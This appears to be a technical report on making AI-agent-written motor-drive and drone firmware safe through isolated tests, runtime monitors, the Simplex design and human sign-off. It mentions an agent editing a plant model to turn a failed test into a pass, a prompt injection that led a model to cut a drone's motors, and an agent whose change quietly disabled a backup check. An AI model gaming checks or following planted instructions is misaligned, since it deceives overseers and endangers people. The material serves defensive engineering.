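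The motor drive needs one more safeguard because the agent also writes the code that switches the transistors, and checking the rig's settings cannot prevent a bad switching command. The rig needs its own comparator, separate from the motor-control chip, that turns the transistors off when the current reaches 25 A. Many motor-control chips include a comparator, but firmware often sets its trip level, so an agent could raise the level by accident.

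The agent also should not be able to change anything that decides whether a test passes. If it can edit the plant model, it may be able to turn a failure into a pass by changing the inductance from 50 to 100 µH. The tests, plant model, sensor scales and recordings should be on a computer that the agent cannot write to. The agent then needs only a few commands, such as loading firmware, starting a permitted test and reading the result.

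Existing benchmarks separate the agent from the tests. *EmbedGym* runs the agent and the simulator in separate isolated software environments (containers) and resets the simulated devices before every run. In *Closed-loop evaluation of LLM agents for embedded software development*, the agent can edit only the files meant for its program. LoopHIL also records a digital fingerprint of every program it loads, so a reviewer can confirm that the tested firmware is the firmware submitted for release.

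### Bugs left in widely used autopilots

ArduPilot and PX4 have had far more testing and flight time than a new AI-written controller is likely to have, so their bugs give some idea of what testing and flight time fail to catch.

Timperley, Afzal and colleagues (2018), in *Crashing simulated planes is cheap*, examined 228 bugs that ArduPilot's developers had fixed by October 2017. The software was running on more than a million vehicles at the time of the study. The researchers had expected most of the bugs to be hard to reproduce in simulation, but few needed special conditions.

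| What the bug needs in order to appear | Bugs out of 228 |
|---|---|
| A particular configuration | 81 |
| Something in the surroundings, such as wind | 22 |
| Events that happen at the same time | 13 |
| Physical hardware | 10 |

In one bug, if the operator armed a drone's motors twice and then disarmed them, they could not be armed again. In another, one missing line of code caused a parachute command sent to a disarmed drone to also start a motor. Desktop simulation can reproduce both bugs with a few commands, but only if someone thinks to try them.

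These figures probably understate the need for real hardware. The study covers only bugs that someone had found and fixed, and simple bugs are easier to find. It also leaves out ArduPilot's shared libraries, which contain the code that communicates with sensors. Another study of ArduPilot and PX4, *A study on software bugs in unmanned aircraft systems*, found that mishandled sensor readings were the leading cause of crashes due to bugs. Simulations in that study suggested that the projects' records understated how common and serious these bugs were.

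In *Mission (Im)Possible*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for unreported bugs. They had GPT-5.4 read selected parts of both autopilots, suggest possible faults and write a simulated flight to test each one. A second model examined the flight logs, and two experts reviewed what remained.

| Stage | Possible faults remaining |
|---|---|
| The model's suggestions | 428 |
| After removing those that need hardware missing from the simulation | 193 |
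| After the simulated flights and log analysis | 147 |
| After expert review | 107 |
| After removing duplicates | 105 |

In 57 of the 105 confirmed faults, the software mishandled a command, for example by accepting a negative radius for a permitted flight area. Another 29 arose when parts of the program held inconsistent information. In 11, the software did not follow its communication standard, and in eight it failed to apply a safeguard.

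One of the inconsistencies resembles the motor drive's mismatched current targets. When an operator pauses a PX4 mission, one part of the program records the pause while another may still use the next waypoint. If it does, the drone reports that it is holding position but keeps flying. In another case, when the operator uploads a new no-fly zone during a mission, PX4 accepts it but does not reliably recheck the route, so the drone can fly into the zone.

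Years of flying had not revealed these faults, even though desktop simulation can reproduce them. More hours of ordinary operation would probably not have helped much, because the faults depend on unusual sequences of commands. For AI-written firmware, this is a reason to have a language model suggest difficult cases that people would not think of, and to confirm them with a simulator or rig.

The total is probably also incomplete. Liang and colleagues never tested the 235 suggestions that needed cameras, winches or other hardware, so some of those may be real faults. In a separate trial, their log analysis missed 6 of 25 faulty flights. Liang and colleagues also left out sensor drivers and low-level controllers, which carry most of the risk in a motor drive.

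### How much failure-free running proves

If a rig runs for a long time without a failure, the result supports a limit on the failure rate. Assume that failures occur at random, at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of running for n hours without one is then e^(−λn), which falls to 5% when λn is about 3. After n failure-free hours, the engineer can therefore say with 95% confidence that:

failure rate < 3/n per hour

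| Failure-free running | How long it takes | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | Six weeks on one rig | 1 in 333 hours |
| 100,000 hours | 14 months on ten rigs | 1 in 33,000 hours |
| 3 billion hours | 342 years on 1,000 rigs | 1 in a billion hours |

The last row is close to what people have required of flight controls and other life-critical systems. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. At that rate, even with 10,000 copies of the system running at once, you would wait 114 years on average for the first failure.

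Fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the decline in the failure rate does not solve the problem. Butler and Finelli applied this method to a program whose failure rate had fallen from 98% of inputs to 0.08% as programmers removed bugs. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

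The other shortcut is to run several separately written versions and take a vote on their outputs. Voting relies on the versions failing independently, so that two rarely fail together. In an experiment with 27 versions of one program, versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Versions written by the same language model may share even more mistakes.

Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of software reliability anyone can justify scientifically are relatively modest. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but recognises that it is hard to demonstrate ultra-high reliability this way.

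Even a long test may not rule out many failures across a large fleet. If a manufacturer sells 10,000 drives that each run for 2,000 hours a year, a limit of one failure per 333 hours allows about 60,000 failures a year. The actual number could be far lower, but six weeks of testing on one rig would not show that.

The calculation also assumes that the test hours represent real use. A thousand hours at a constant speed provides little evidence about emergency stops. Strictly speaking, the hours count only for the firmware version that ran them, so if an agent revises the firmware every day, the count restarts daily. Desktop simulation can run faster than real time, as ArduPilot's automated tests did in Timperley and colleagues' study, but a hardware-in-the-loop rig has to run at the speed of the real board.

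### What the simulated plant leaves out

A simulated motor has only the physics in its model, so a shaft modeled as rigid will never resonate. A rig on a desk also will not reproduce the vibration that can shake a connector loose or disturb a drone's motion sensors.

A motor's properties change as it heats up during operation. The resistance of copper rises by about 0.4% per °C, so a winding that warms by 80 °C has almost a third more resistance than at the start. The motor's magnets also weaken. A rig that simulates the motor with fixed values doesn't test how the controller handles these changes.

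The rig's signals are also cleaner than those in a real drive. When transistors switch 20 A in a fraction of a microsecond, they can induce a voltage spike in a nearby sensor wire. If the code reads the current at that instant, it may detect an over-current that did not happen and stop the motor. Moving the reading by a microsecond may fix the problem, but engineers can only find out when the spikes occur by measuring them on the real drive.

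Capacitors lose capacitance, bearings stiffen and sensor offsets drift over years, longer than any test programme lasts. Engineers can put estimated end-of-life values into the plant model, or speed up some of the wear by running a real machine in a heated chamber, but both methods require them to know in advance what will change.

Some rare events depend only on how long the firmware has been running. For example, a 32-bit millisecond counter returns to zero after 49.7 days. If the code handles this badly, the drive may ignore a timeout or stop without warning. A six-week test would miss the fault because it ends about a week before the counter resets. The engineer can test the reset in seconds by starting the counter just below its limit, but only if they know the counter exists.

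## Monitoring the controller while it runs

A runtime monitor is a separate component that checks the running machine and acts when a stated condition fails. It can limit the harm from a fault that every earlier check missed, because it responds to the failed condition whatever caused it. If the motor drive's millisecond counter returns to zero after 49.7 days and the code leaves the output fully on, a comparator set to 25 A still switches the transistors off. A monitor only helps if it measures the right quantity and acts in time.

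### Kinds of monitor

| Monitor | What it checks | Fault it would catch in the motor drive | Fault it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watchdog timer | The code reports in on time | The current loop stops running | The loop runs on time with a reversed sign |
| Range and rate checks | A value and its rate of change are physically possible | A reading jumps by 30 A in one period | A sensor frozen at a plausible value |
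| Temporal-logic monitor | Events follow a rule about order and time | The output comes back on 50 µs after a trip | A hazard that no rule mentions |
| Model check | The machine responds as its model predicts | Someone has fitted a 50 µH motor | A wrong target that the motor follows correctly |
| Hardware trip | A voltage or current stays below a set level | The output sticks fully on | The motor turns the wrong way at a normal current |

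A watchdog timer is a counter that switches the machine off or restarts the processor unless the code resets it in time. The current loop should do the reset, after it has received a fresh reading and written a new command. An agent might instead put the reset in a simple timer interrupt, which can keep resetting the watchdog after the current loop has stopped. Many general-purpose watchdogs time out in milliseconds, which is too slow for the drive because it must respond to missing readings within 83 µs.

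A monitor needs memory to check rules about time. One such rule, written in the requirements as a signal temporal logic formula, is that the drive's output must stay off for 100 ms after an over-current. The monitor cannot look 100 ms ahead, so it sets a counter to 2,000 control periods at each over-current, counts down, and raises an alarm if the output comes on before the counter reaches zero. It also needs a circuit that records brief pulses, because the output could switch on and off again between two readings.

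Engineers can generate such monitors from a written rule. NASA's Copilot turns a short description of the rule into C code that uses a fixed amount of memory. R2U2 can run its monitors on an FPGA, outside the main processor. *A Survey of Challenges for Runtime Verification from Advanced Application Domains* (2018) describes a drone in which R2U2 used an FPGA already on board and read sensor values from the data bus without altering them. The monitor therefore needed no changes to the flight software and could not slow it down.

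A monitor's own code can be wrong too. In *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*, Scott, Perez and colleagues (2026) present a tool that proves that each Copilot monitor's C code raises the same alarms as its original description for every input. While building it, they found several bugs in Copilot's compiler. One bug made the function that gives a number's sign return 1 for zero instead of 0. A motor-drive monitor that used this function to check direction would report a stationary motor as turning forwards.

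NASA's Langley Research Center has flown drones with monitors that the tool verified. The monitors warned of dangerous mode changes before they happened, such as a switch to autopilot without a satellite signal. The proof assumes that the C compiler is correct and that the code responding to an alarm does not corrupt the monitor's memory. It does not show that the engineer chose the right rule.

ModelPlex starts from a proof about a machine and derives the checks that the real machine must pass for the proof to apply. The motor drive's KeYmaera X proof gives two:

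- **The controller's decision:** the voltage is between −24 and 24 V if the current is at most 27 A, and exactly −24 V otherwise.
- **The motor's response:** within at most 50 µs, the current changes by the voltage times the elapsed time, divided by the inductance.

In practice, both kinds of check need a small tolerance for measurement error. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* extends ModelPlex to machines whose sensors do not reveal their full state. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) explains that the second kind of check distinguishes ModelPlex from monitors that cover only the controller's decisions.

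The second check would detect a 50 µH motor, because the current would change twice as fast as predicted, but it could do so too late to prevent damage. If the code applies 24 V when the current is already 27 A, the current reaches 51 A within one period, and the transistors fail before the next reading arrives. A safer design tests the motor at start-up with a 2 V pulse. The current should then rise by 1 A in one period, and a rise of 2 A would show that the motor is the wrong one without causing damage.

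### The Simplex design

Simplex, which the computer scientist Lui Sha set out in a 2001 article, is the best-known design for using a controller that nobody can fully verify. It has three parts:

- The untrusted controller normally runs the machine.
- The fallback controller is simpler and better checked.
- The decision logic selects which controller's commands reach the machine.

In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the principle with a sorting example. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but not a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the list, without adding or changing any items, and check that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, they use the slow program instead, so the final list is always correct, whoever wrote the fast one.

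A control command is harder to check, because the right command may be unknown. The decision logic therefore tests whether the fallback could still keep the machine safe after the command takes effect. If so, it allows the command, even a poor one.

The fallback's recovery region is the set of states from which it can keep the machine safe, and it is smaller than the set of safe states. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's seminar presentation of Sha's article, compares waiting until the machine reaches the edge of the safe states to trying to stop a car just before it hits a wall. A Lyapunov function can define the recovery region, because a machine that starts inside the region stays there under the fallback's control.

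For the motor drive, the simplest control law could be the fallback. It guarantees recovery as long as its Lyapunov function V is at most 2,430. Suppose the current is 10 A and the target is −10 A, a deviation of 20 A, and the untrusted controller proposes a voltage for the next period.

| Effect of the proposed command | V | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Adds 6 A | 1,831 | Accept |
| Adds 12 A | 2,782 | Reject and use the fallback's command |

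Both commands move the current in the wrong direction. The decision logic accepts the first because the fallback could still correct it. It rejects the second because that command would take the drive outside the region that the proof covers, even though the resulting current of 22 A would not trip a comparator set at 25 A.

Sha's main real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is complex and optimised for a wide range of conditions. Its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within the region that the secondary one can handle.

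Engineers can calculate the recovery region in advance, as above, or have the machine predict while it runs whether the fallback would succeed from its current state. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that checking at runtime can give the untrusted controller more freedom but risks missing deadlines on embedded hardware. The motor drive, with its control period of 50 µs, would almost certainly need a region calculated in advance.

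### When to hand over

The fallback must take control while it can still keep the machine safe. If a single quantity has an upper limit, the latest safe point follows from three subtractions:

hand-over level = L − b − r × (t₁ + t₂) − e

- L is the level that the true value must never exceed.
- b is how much further the value can rise after the fallback takes effect.
- r is the fastest rise that the untrusted controller could cause.
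- t₁ is the longest time needed to detect the problem, including the wait for the next check.
- t₂ is the longest time between detection and the fallback taking effect.
- e is the largest sensor error.

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common version of this rule, which shrinks the recovery region by the largest change possible in one time step.

For the motor drive, L is 40 A. The fallback is to switch off every transistor. The current then falls, so b is zero. Suppose the sensor error is at most 1 A. The requirements allow 40 µs for the comparator to detect an over-current and switch the transistors off. A check inside the current loop could take 70 µs, made up of a 50 µs wait for the next reading, 18 µs of computing and 2 µs of switching.

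| Monitor | Longest delay | Hand-over level at 100 µH | Hand-over level at 70 µH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware comparator | 40 µs | 29.4 A | 25.3 A |
| Check in the current loop | 70 µs | 22.2 A | 15.0 A |
| Software check every millisecond | 1,000 µs or more | None | None |

The last column matters because the winding's inductance can fall to 70 µH at high current. At that inductance, a comparator set at 25 A is still just low enough, but a check in the current loop would have to trip at 15 A. Normal operation uses up to 20 A, so that check would sometimes switch off a drive that was working normally.

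The millisecond check has no safe setting, because the current could rise by 240 A between two checks. With a rise that large, the formula gives a negative level. The current takes 83 µs to climb from 20 A to 40 A, so the transistors could fail more than 900 µs before the next check, and better software on the same schedule would not help.

### A drone geofence

A geofence is a boundary that a drone must not cross. The same rule applies, but the quantity to watch is the distance to the fence, and the drone keeps moving after it starts to brake:

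hand-over distance = v × t + v² ÷ (2a) + e

Here v is the speed towards the fence, t the total delay, a the braking deceleration and e the position error. Suppose the delay is 0.5 s, the drone can brake at 5 m/s² and its position is accurate to 3 m.

| Speed | Travel during the delay | Braking distance | Position error | Hand over at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 5 m | 10 m | 3 m | 18 m |
| 15 m/s | 7.5 m | 22.5 m | 3 m | 33 m |
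| 30 m/s | 15 m | 90 m | 3 m | 108 m |

At 15 m/s, a check that runs ten times a second adds at most 1.5 m to the distance the drone needs, so ordinary software is fast enough. Braking matters more, because if a tailwind cuts the deceleration to 3 m/s², that distance grows from 33 m to 48 m.

The formula also assumes a constant speed during the delay, but an untrusted controller may accelerate. If the faulty code accelerates towards the fence at 5 m/s² for that half second, the drone reaches 17.5 m/s and needs about 42 m. An engineer who has tested only steady-speed approaches would set the distance too short.

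### Tests on aircraft and drones

Aviation calls this approach run-time assurance. The US Air Force uses it on F-16s to prevent crashes into the ground. When impact is imminent, the system takes control, rolls the aircraft level and pulls up, then returns control to the pilot.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a gentler system on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. As the aircraft approaches a limit, the system gradually blends the pilot's commands with those of a backup manoeuvre, a level 180° turn. It adjusts how much it intervenes by repeatedly predicting whether this turn would still keep the aircraft within its limits.

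During five flights in September 2024, a human pilot tried to break limits on altitude, location and acceleration. The researchers report that the system passed all 14 tests. The aircraft stayed between the 18,700-foot floor and the 22,700-foot ceiling and did not cross the geofence.

The acceleration limit held less strictly. The system never commanded more than 4 g, but the measured acceleration exceeded the limit by fractions of a g because the actuator model was simpler than the real actuators. A slightly lower command limit would have allowed for this. The aircraft also bobbed up and down while the pilot pushed against an altitude limit, and the system began to intervene relatively far from the floor.

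These tests are good evidence that the method works on a real jet under deliberate attack, but they cannot establish a low failure rate. Even if the 14 tests were a random sample of difficult situations, the true failure rate could be almost 20% at 95% confidence. A person also flew every test, and faulty software could issue commands that a pilot would not.

The same researchers describe an earlier quadrotor that stopped from over 100 km/h without crossing a vertical geofence. With the values assumed in the table, a drone at that speed would have to start the handover 94 m before the fence.

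Monitoring also worked when language models steered a drone live. Ramos Silva and Burke ran 110 trials in which the mission would have taken the drone outside its permitted zone. The models declined in 48 trials, the server between the model and the autopilot blocked the command in the other 62, and no drone left the zone.

Another safeguard in that system failed because it relied on the model it was supposed to restrain. Before cutting the motors, the server required the model to return a one-time code as confirmation. When the researchers planted a malicious instruction in the model's input, a model that followed it returned the code and cut the motors. Tests also exposed faults in the safety layer, including an altitude check that could have hidden a geofence breach. The researchers fixed these faults, but a team that had not attacked its own monitor might have missed them.

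A monitor can protect a machine and also help it finish its job. *Aero-VPA* (2026) tested a drone that had a learned controller, with and without a safety shield whose rules can make the drone hold or back away. On one mission, the drone succeeded in 7 of 36 attempts without the shield. With it, the drone succeeded in 20 of 36 attempts in one series and 19 of 36 in another. But across all five missions, the shielded drone succeeded in only 94 of 180 attempts.

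### The ASTM F3269 standard

The main published standard for this approach is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269. ASTM lists the 2021 edition as active. The standard has unmanned aircraft in mind, though it may also suit crewed aircraft and ground systems. Its four trusted components are close to the Simplex design:

- The input manager checks incoming data.
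- The safety monitor detects misbehaviour.
- The switch selects one source of commands.
- The recovery function keeps the aircraft safe.

The untrusted "complex function" can be any software or hardware that lacks the evidence aviation normally requires, including machine learning and off-the-shelf products. Code written by an AI agent would fit this description.

Designers must quantify every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. They must also prevent harmful jolts when control switches from one controller to another. In the motor drive, a fallback controller with its own accumulated-error term could cause such a jolt if that term had been growing while the other controller was running the motor.

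The standard permits operation only where a monitor can detect the problem and a recovery function can deal with it. For a drone, that function could be an immediate landing.

| Place | Can the monitor detect a breach? | Is the fallback safe? | May the drone fly there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open field | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Empty street with poor satellite reception | No | Yes | No |
| Crowded stadium | Yes | No | No |

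Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain in *ASTM F3269* that the trusted components need the same level of assurance that the complex function would have needed without them. If a fault in the flight controller could destroy the aircraft, the monitor and fallback must meet the strictest level. The approach saves effort only if these components are much simpler than the code they supervise.

One aim of the 2021 edition is to let manufacturers upgrade the complex function after certification with as few changes to the approval as possible. This suits AI-written firmware, which an agent may revise every day. Evidence about an unchanged monitor can remain valid when the main code changes, as long as the new code cannot affect the monitor or the assumptions behind it.

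Ramos Silva and Burke identify two ways their system falls short of the standard. No formal safety assessment determined how rigorously they had to develop the monitor, and it mostly refuses commands instead of handing control to a recovery function. Refusing a command may be enough for a hovering drone, but not for one already moving too fast towards a fence.

The standard does not cover the integration of hardware and software. A designer could meet its requirements for the monitor and still need separate evidence that the switch-off signal reaches the correct pin.

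### Monitors written by language models

Language models could make monitors easier to write, but there is little direct evidence from real-time control. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) proposes that models draft rules and predict what a machine may do next, while formal tools build the monitor and enforce its decisions. The paper reports no experiments. One practical reason for dividing the work this way is that a model may respond too late for a machine with strict deadlines.

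*LabGuard* (2026) uses a similar division for laboratory robots. It converts safety rules written in ordinary language into a structured form and compiles them into monitors before the robot starts work. No language model runs inside the control loop, so engineers can inspect and test the exact monitor that will supervise the robot.

Getting the rule right is the difficult step. *TLA+-Bench* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a related task, writing specifications in TLA+, a formal language that describes how a system may change over time. The strongest model's specifications were correct 16% of the time, or 26% when it was given the names used in the system's interface. All the models wrote valid TLA+ far more often than they wrote correct specifications. Many of these specifications describe whole systems, so a model might do better on a single rule such as the drive's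 over-current limit.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats a generated monitor as a proposal, not as evidence of safety. For the motor drive, an agent might write `i > 25` when the required condition is `|i| > 25`, and the monitor would then miss any over-current in the negative direction.

To test the monitor, an engineer can replay recordings with known faults through it and then inject the same faults on a test rig. The recordings should also include demanding but fault-free operation, because a monitor that always raises an alarm would otherwise pass. Someone other than the agent that wrote the monitor should supply the recordings, so that they don't repeat the agent's mistakes.

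### Whether the main code's origin still matters

The Simplex argument implies that, with a good enough monitor, it doesn't matter whether a specialist or an agent wrote the main code, but only for one property at a time. The drive's KeYmaera X proof holds for any control law that obeys the 27 A rule. If a separate monitor enforces that rule, and the proof's other assumptions hold, the main code cannot push the current above 39 A, however bad the code is.

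The argument covers only the properties that the monitor checks. An agent could reverse the direction of the speed target while leaving the current loop correct. The motor would then turn backwards at a normal current, and a conveyor could crush someone without tripping the comparator.

A monitor also doesn't make the machine useful, since code that trips the drive at every start is safe but keeps the machine from doing its job. ASTM advises designers not to use run-time assurance as a substitute for good design of the complex function.

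Better main code lowers the risk even for the monitored property, because no real monitor works every time. Suppose the drive's hardware trip fails once in every 10,000 times it is needed, and the drive runs 2,000 hours a year.

| How often the main code needs the trip | Average time between failures to stop an over-current |
|---|---|
| Once a year | 10,000 years |
| Once an hour | 5 years |

The monitor is the same whether a person or an AI wrote the controller, but the quality of the code determines how often the machine has to rely on this last defence. A manufacturer should therefore record every trip and investigate it as a fault, even when the monitor worked as intended.

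### Shared parts

Simplex relies on the assumption that a fault in the main code cannot also disable the monitor or the fallback. According to Sha, engineers must verify that the untrusted software cannot corrupt the trusted parts, that the trusted parts meet their deadlines, and that the fallback works despite every fault the design is supposed to tolerate.

These properties are hard to guarantee on one processor. The main code's stack could overflow and overwrite the monitor's 25 A limit with a much larger number. An interrupt that never ends could stop both controllers. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects the machine only from faults in the complex controller. If an operating system crash stops the decision logic, the machine loses that protection. Memory protection prevents the main code from overwriting the limit. Putting the monitor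 on a separate chip can protect against that fault and against crashes or interrupts that would stop the monitor.

A separate processor does not help if both controllers rely on the same bad measurement. If the drive's comparator and current loop share an amplifier whose output cannot represent more than 24 A, the comparator will never detect 25 A. For a geofence, a satellite position that is wrong by 50 m gives the same error to the navigation code and the monitor. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) lists sensors, power, processors, communication, timing and memory among the shared parts that a safety case must analyse.

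This can happen even in a mature aircraft with several layers of redundancy. On 1 August 2005, a Boeing 777 flying from Australia to Malaysia on autopilot suffered a serious upset. Johnson and Holloway's *The Dangers of Failure Masking in Fault-Tolerant Software* reports that investigators found a software anomaly that let in data from a sensor already known to be faulty. A second control law fed with the same data would have had the same problem.

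Physical failures can also alter how the machine responds, so a fallback designed for the intact machine may no longer work, as Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha note in *RSimplex*. For example, a drone with a damaged propeller may brake more slowly and pull to one side. It could then cross the fence even if the monitor hands control to the fallback at the calculated distance.

A hardware trip can fail unnoticed because it may go unused for years. The drive can test its comparator at every start by feeding in a signal equivalent to 26 A and confirming that the transistors stay off when the code tries to turn them on. The test should use the real switch-off path, since a working comparator can't turn the transistors off if its output wire has broken.

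### False alarms and repeated switching

A monitor that checks often has many chances to raise a false alarm. If electrical noise causes a false reading above 25 A once in every million checks, a monitor that checks 20,000 times a second would stop the drive every 50 seconds on average.

Requiring two high readings in a row would reduce this to about one false stop in 19 months of running, if the noise were random. But noise from the transistors may recur at the same point in every cycle, which would make two false readings in a row common. The second reading would also add 50 µs to the detection time, during which the current can rise by 12 A. A better solution for the comparator is a filter that ignores pulses shorter than 2 µs, because the current can rise by only 0.5 A in that time.

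Frequent false alarms also tempt people to raise the limit or switch the monitor off. ASTM recommends choosing a threshold with an acceptable false-alarm rate. That may not be possible if the normal operating range is too close to the dangerous range, as with the current-loop check that would have to trip at 15 A.

Returning control too early can make the drone switch repeatedly between controllers, and each switch could disturb its flight. If the geofence monitor hands control back as soon as the drone is more than 33 m from the fence, the faulty code may immediately turn towards the fence again. One remedy is to return control only at a greater distance, such as 45 m. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) adds a minimum time under the fallback, so that the machine settles before the main controller resumes.

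Neither remedy fixes a permanent fault. The motor drive with integrator wind-up would trip, wait 100 ms, restart and trip again, almost ten times a second. Each restart sends another pulse of high current through the transistors. The monitor should therefore count the trips and, after, say, three in ten seconds, keep the drive off until a person resets it.

### When there is no safe fallback

Switching off the transistors protects a fan motor at any moment, but a drone's options depend on where it is and how it is flying. It can usually hover, return to its starting point or land. If the motors or the attitude controller fail, a parachute may be the only option left. A parachute that needs 30 m to open does not protect a drone at 10 m, a height every drone passes through during take-off and landing.

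A hoist has a short gap of the same kind. If its brake takes 100 ms to engage after the motor switches off, a stationary load could fall up to 5 cm in that time. That may be harmless above an empty floor but not above someone's hand. The controller can close the gap by holding the load with the motor until the brake has engaged, but then the motor-control code has to work during those 100 ms.

During such phases, the monitor can detect the fault but has nothing safe to switch to. The designer can sometimes avoid the phase, for instance by keeping people away from the landing area. Otherwise, the main code has to meet the standard that the fallback would have met during the phase. For a drone below 30 m, that includes the attitude controller and the code that reads its motion sensors.

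## Human review and sign-off

A drone flying too low for its parachute to work depends entirely on its main code, so someone has to decide before it flies that the code is good enough. Sign-off is a named person's recorded acceptance that the evidence is enough for release. The signer judges whether the evidence addresses the right questions and applies to the machine that customers will receive, but rarely repeats the tests or proofs.

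### What the signer does

The review starts with the requirements. For the motor drive, the signer asks someone who knows the motor where each limit came from, since a limit such as the 40 µs switch-off time may not suit a new motor.

A person has to review the parts of the code that tools cannot check. A test can confirm that an output pin goes low after an over-current, but someone with the circuit diagram has to confirm that low means off. A person also has to judge whether switching off is safe for this load, and whether the programmer's stated reason for breaking a coding rule is true.

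The signer then checks that the evidence belongs to the exact product being released. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from the firmware file that changes if even one byte changes, so comparing fingerprints shows whether the tested binary is the one being released. Parameters such as the sensor scale often sit in a separate file, which needs its own fingerprint. The board revision must also match. Rebuilding the same source with different compiler settings can change the execution time and invalidate the old timing bound.

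Each analysis also depends on assumptions, such as a minimum inductance or a fixed clock frequency. For each assumption, the signer asks what would happen if it were false and who would notice. The final record names who accepted each part, because the engineer who can vouch for the stability calculation may know nothing about the circuit board.

### Reviewing a change to the interrupt routine

Suppose a motor whines at standstill because the current readings are noisy, and an engineer asks a coding agent to smooth them. The agent changes nine lines of the current loop's interrupt handler so that it uses the average of the last four readings. The agent reports that the noise has halved and all tests pass.

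| Question | Evidence to ask for | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which requirement does the change serve? | The agent's instructions and the requirements | None, because nobody has set a limit on noise |
| Which value does the over-current check use? | The changed lines | The average |
| How much delay does the average add? | A new stability calculation | 75 µs, which cuts the phase margin from 63° to 39° |
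| Does the current still settle within 1 ms? | The full recording of the test | No, it takes about 1.2 ms |
| Do both loops still meet their deadlines? | A new timing analysis | Yes, the handler needs 19 µs and the speed loop finishes within 196 µs |
| Did the tests run on this version? | The fingerprint in the test report | No, the agent edited the code again afterwards |

The over-current check is the most serious problem. If the output sticks fully on at 20 A, the true current is 32 A one period later, but the average is only 23 A, so the check does not trip. After two periods the average reaches 29 A and the check trips, 17 µs after the current passed 40 A. With the raw reading, the handler would have switched the transistors off at about 37 A. The hardware comparator still protects the drive, but the drive no longer has a backup, and nobody decided to remove it.

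The settling fault is easy to miss because the agent's test reads the current only once, exactly 1 ms after the target changes from 0 to 10 A. The current overshoots to 14 A and then swings around the target, and it happens to be 9.99 A when the test reads it. It then leaves the permitted 0.5 A band once more before it settles. With a 50 µH motor, the average would leave no phase margin, and the current would keep oscillating.

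The reviewer rejects the change and explains why. The agent's second version takes four readings 1 µs apart within each control period, averages them for the control law, and passes every raw reading to the over-current check. The average now adds only 1.5 µs of delay, which reduces the phase margin by about half a degree. But readings so close together may all contain the same noise, and averaging would then hardly reduce it. Only a measurement on the real drive can show whether they do, so the reviewer requires one before release.

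| Entry in the sign-off record | Content |
|---|---|
| Firmware and parameters | Both fingerprints, with the sensor scale of 20 mV per amp |
| Hardware | Board revision C, with motors of at least 100 µH |
| Evidence | Stability calculation, timing analysis and rig recordings for this version |
| Open condition | Current noise below 0.2 A, measured on the real drive before shipping |
| Accepted by | Control engineer (stability and timing), electrical engineer (sensor and pins), safety lead (release) |

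### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, a flight-control function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor gave a false reading of the wing's angle to the airflow. MCAS responded to its input much as its designers had intended, so the code was not the main problem. Its approval rested on wrong assumptions about the sensor and the pilots.

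The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had assumed pilots would recognise the unwanted movement and counter it promptly. Boeing had tested this in a simulator by triggering the movement directly. It had not simulated the failed sensor, which also set off several other warnings and made the problem much harder to recognise. A congressional investigation later found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012, while the safety analysis assumed four.

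After its early safety analysis of MCAS, Boeing also increased how far the system could move the horizontal tail at a time, from 0.6° in the original design to 2.5° at low speed in the final one. Key certification engineers at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told government auditors that they had not known about the increase. Congress responded with a law that requires makers of large airliners to disclose such safety-critical information to the FAA. The FAA's *Submittal and Disclosure of Safety Critical Information by Applicants* sets out policy under that law.

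The averaged readings in the motor drive are a small example of the same problem. Nine changed lines invalidated a stability calculation and a protection analysis in documents that the agent never opened. A reviewer who looks only at the changed code has no reason to open them either, so each analysis should list the values it depends on.

### What the safety standards require

Three standards govern much of this work. They set stricter rules for software whose failure could do more harm.

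| | DO-178C | ISO 26262 | IEC 61508 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Aircraft software | Electronics in road vehicles | Industrial safety systems, including those in many machines |
| Levels, from least to most strict | E to A | ASIL A to D | SIL 1 to 4 |
| Coverage at the strictest level | Tests show that each condition affects the outcome | The same, highly recommended | The same, highly recommended |
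| Independence | At levels A and B, someone other than the developer performs many checks | Reviewers and assessors are more independent at higher levels | The safety assessor is another person, department or organisation, depending on the level |
| Tools | Qualify a tool if nobody fully checks its output | Rate the harm its errors could do and the chance of catching them | Rate whether its output can affect the program or hide a fault |

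Traceability means documented links between requirements, code and tests. Jama Software's *What Is DO-178C?* explains that every requirement needs code and a test, and every line of code needs a requirement that justifies it. Tracing code back to requirements is especially useful with coding agents, which may add things nobody asked for. For example, the logging call that made the speed loop miss its deadline would have had no requirement to link to.

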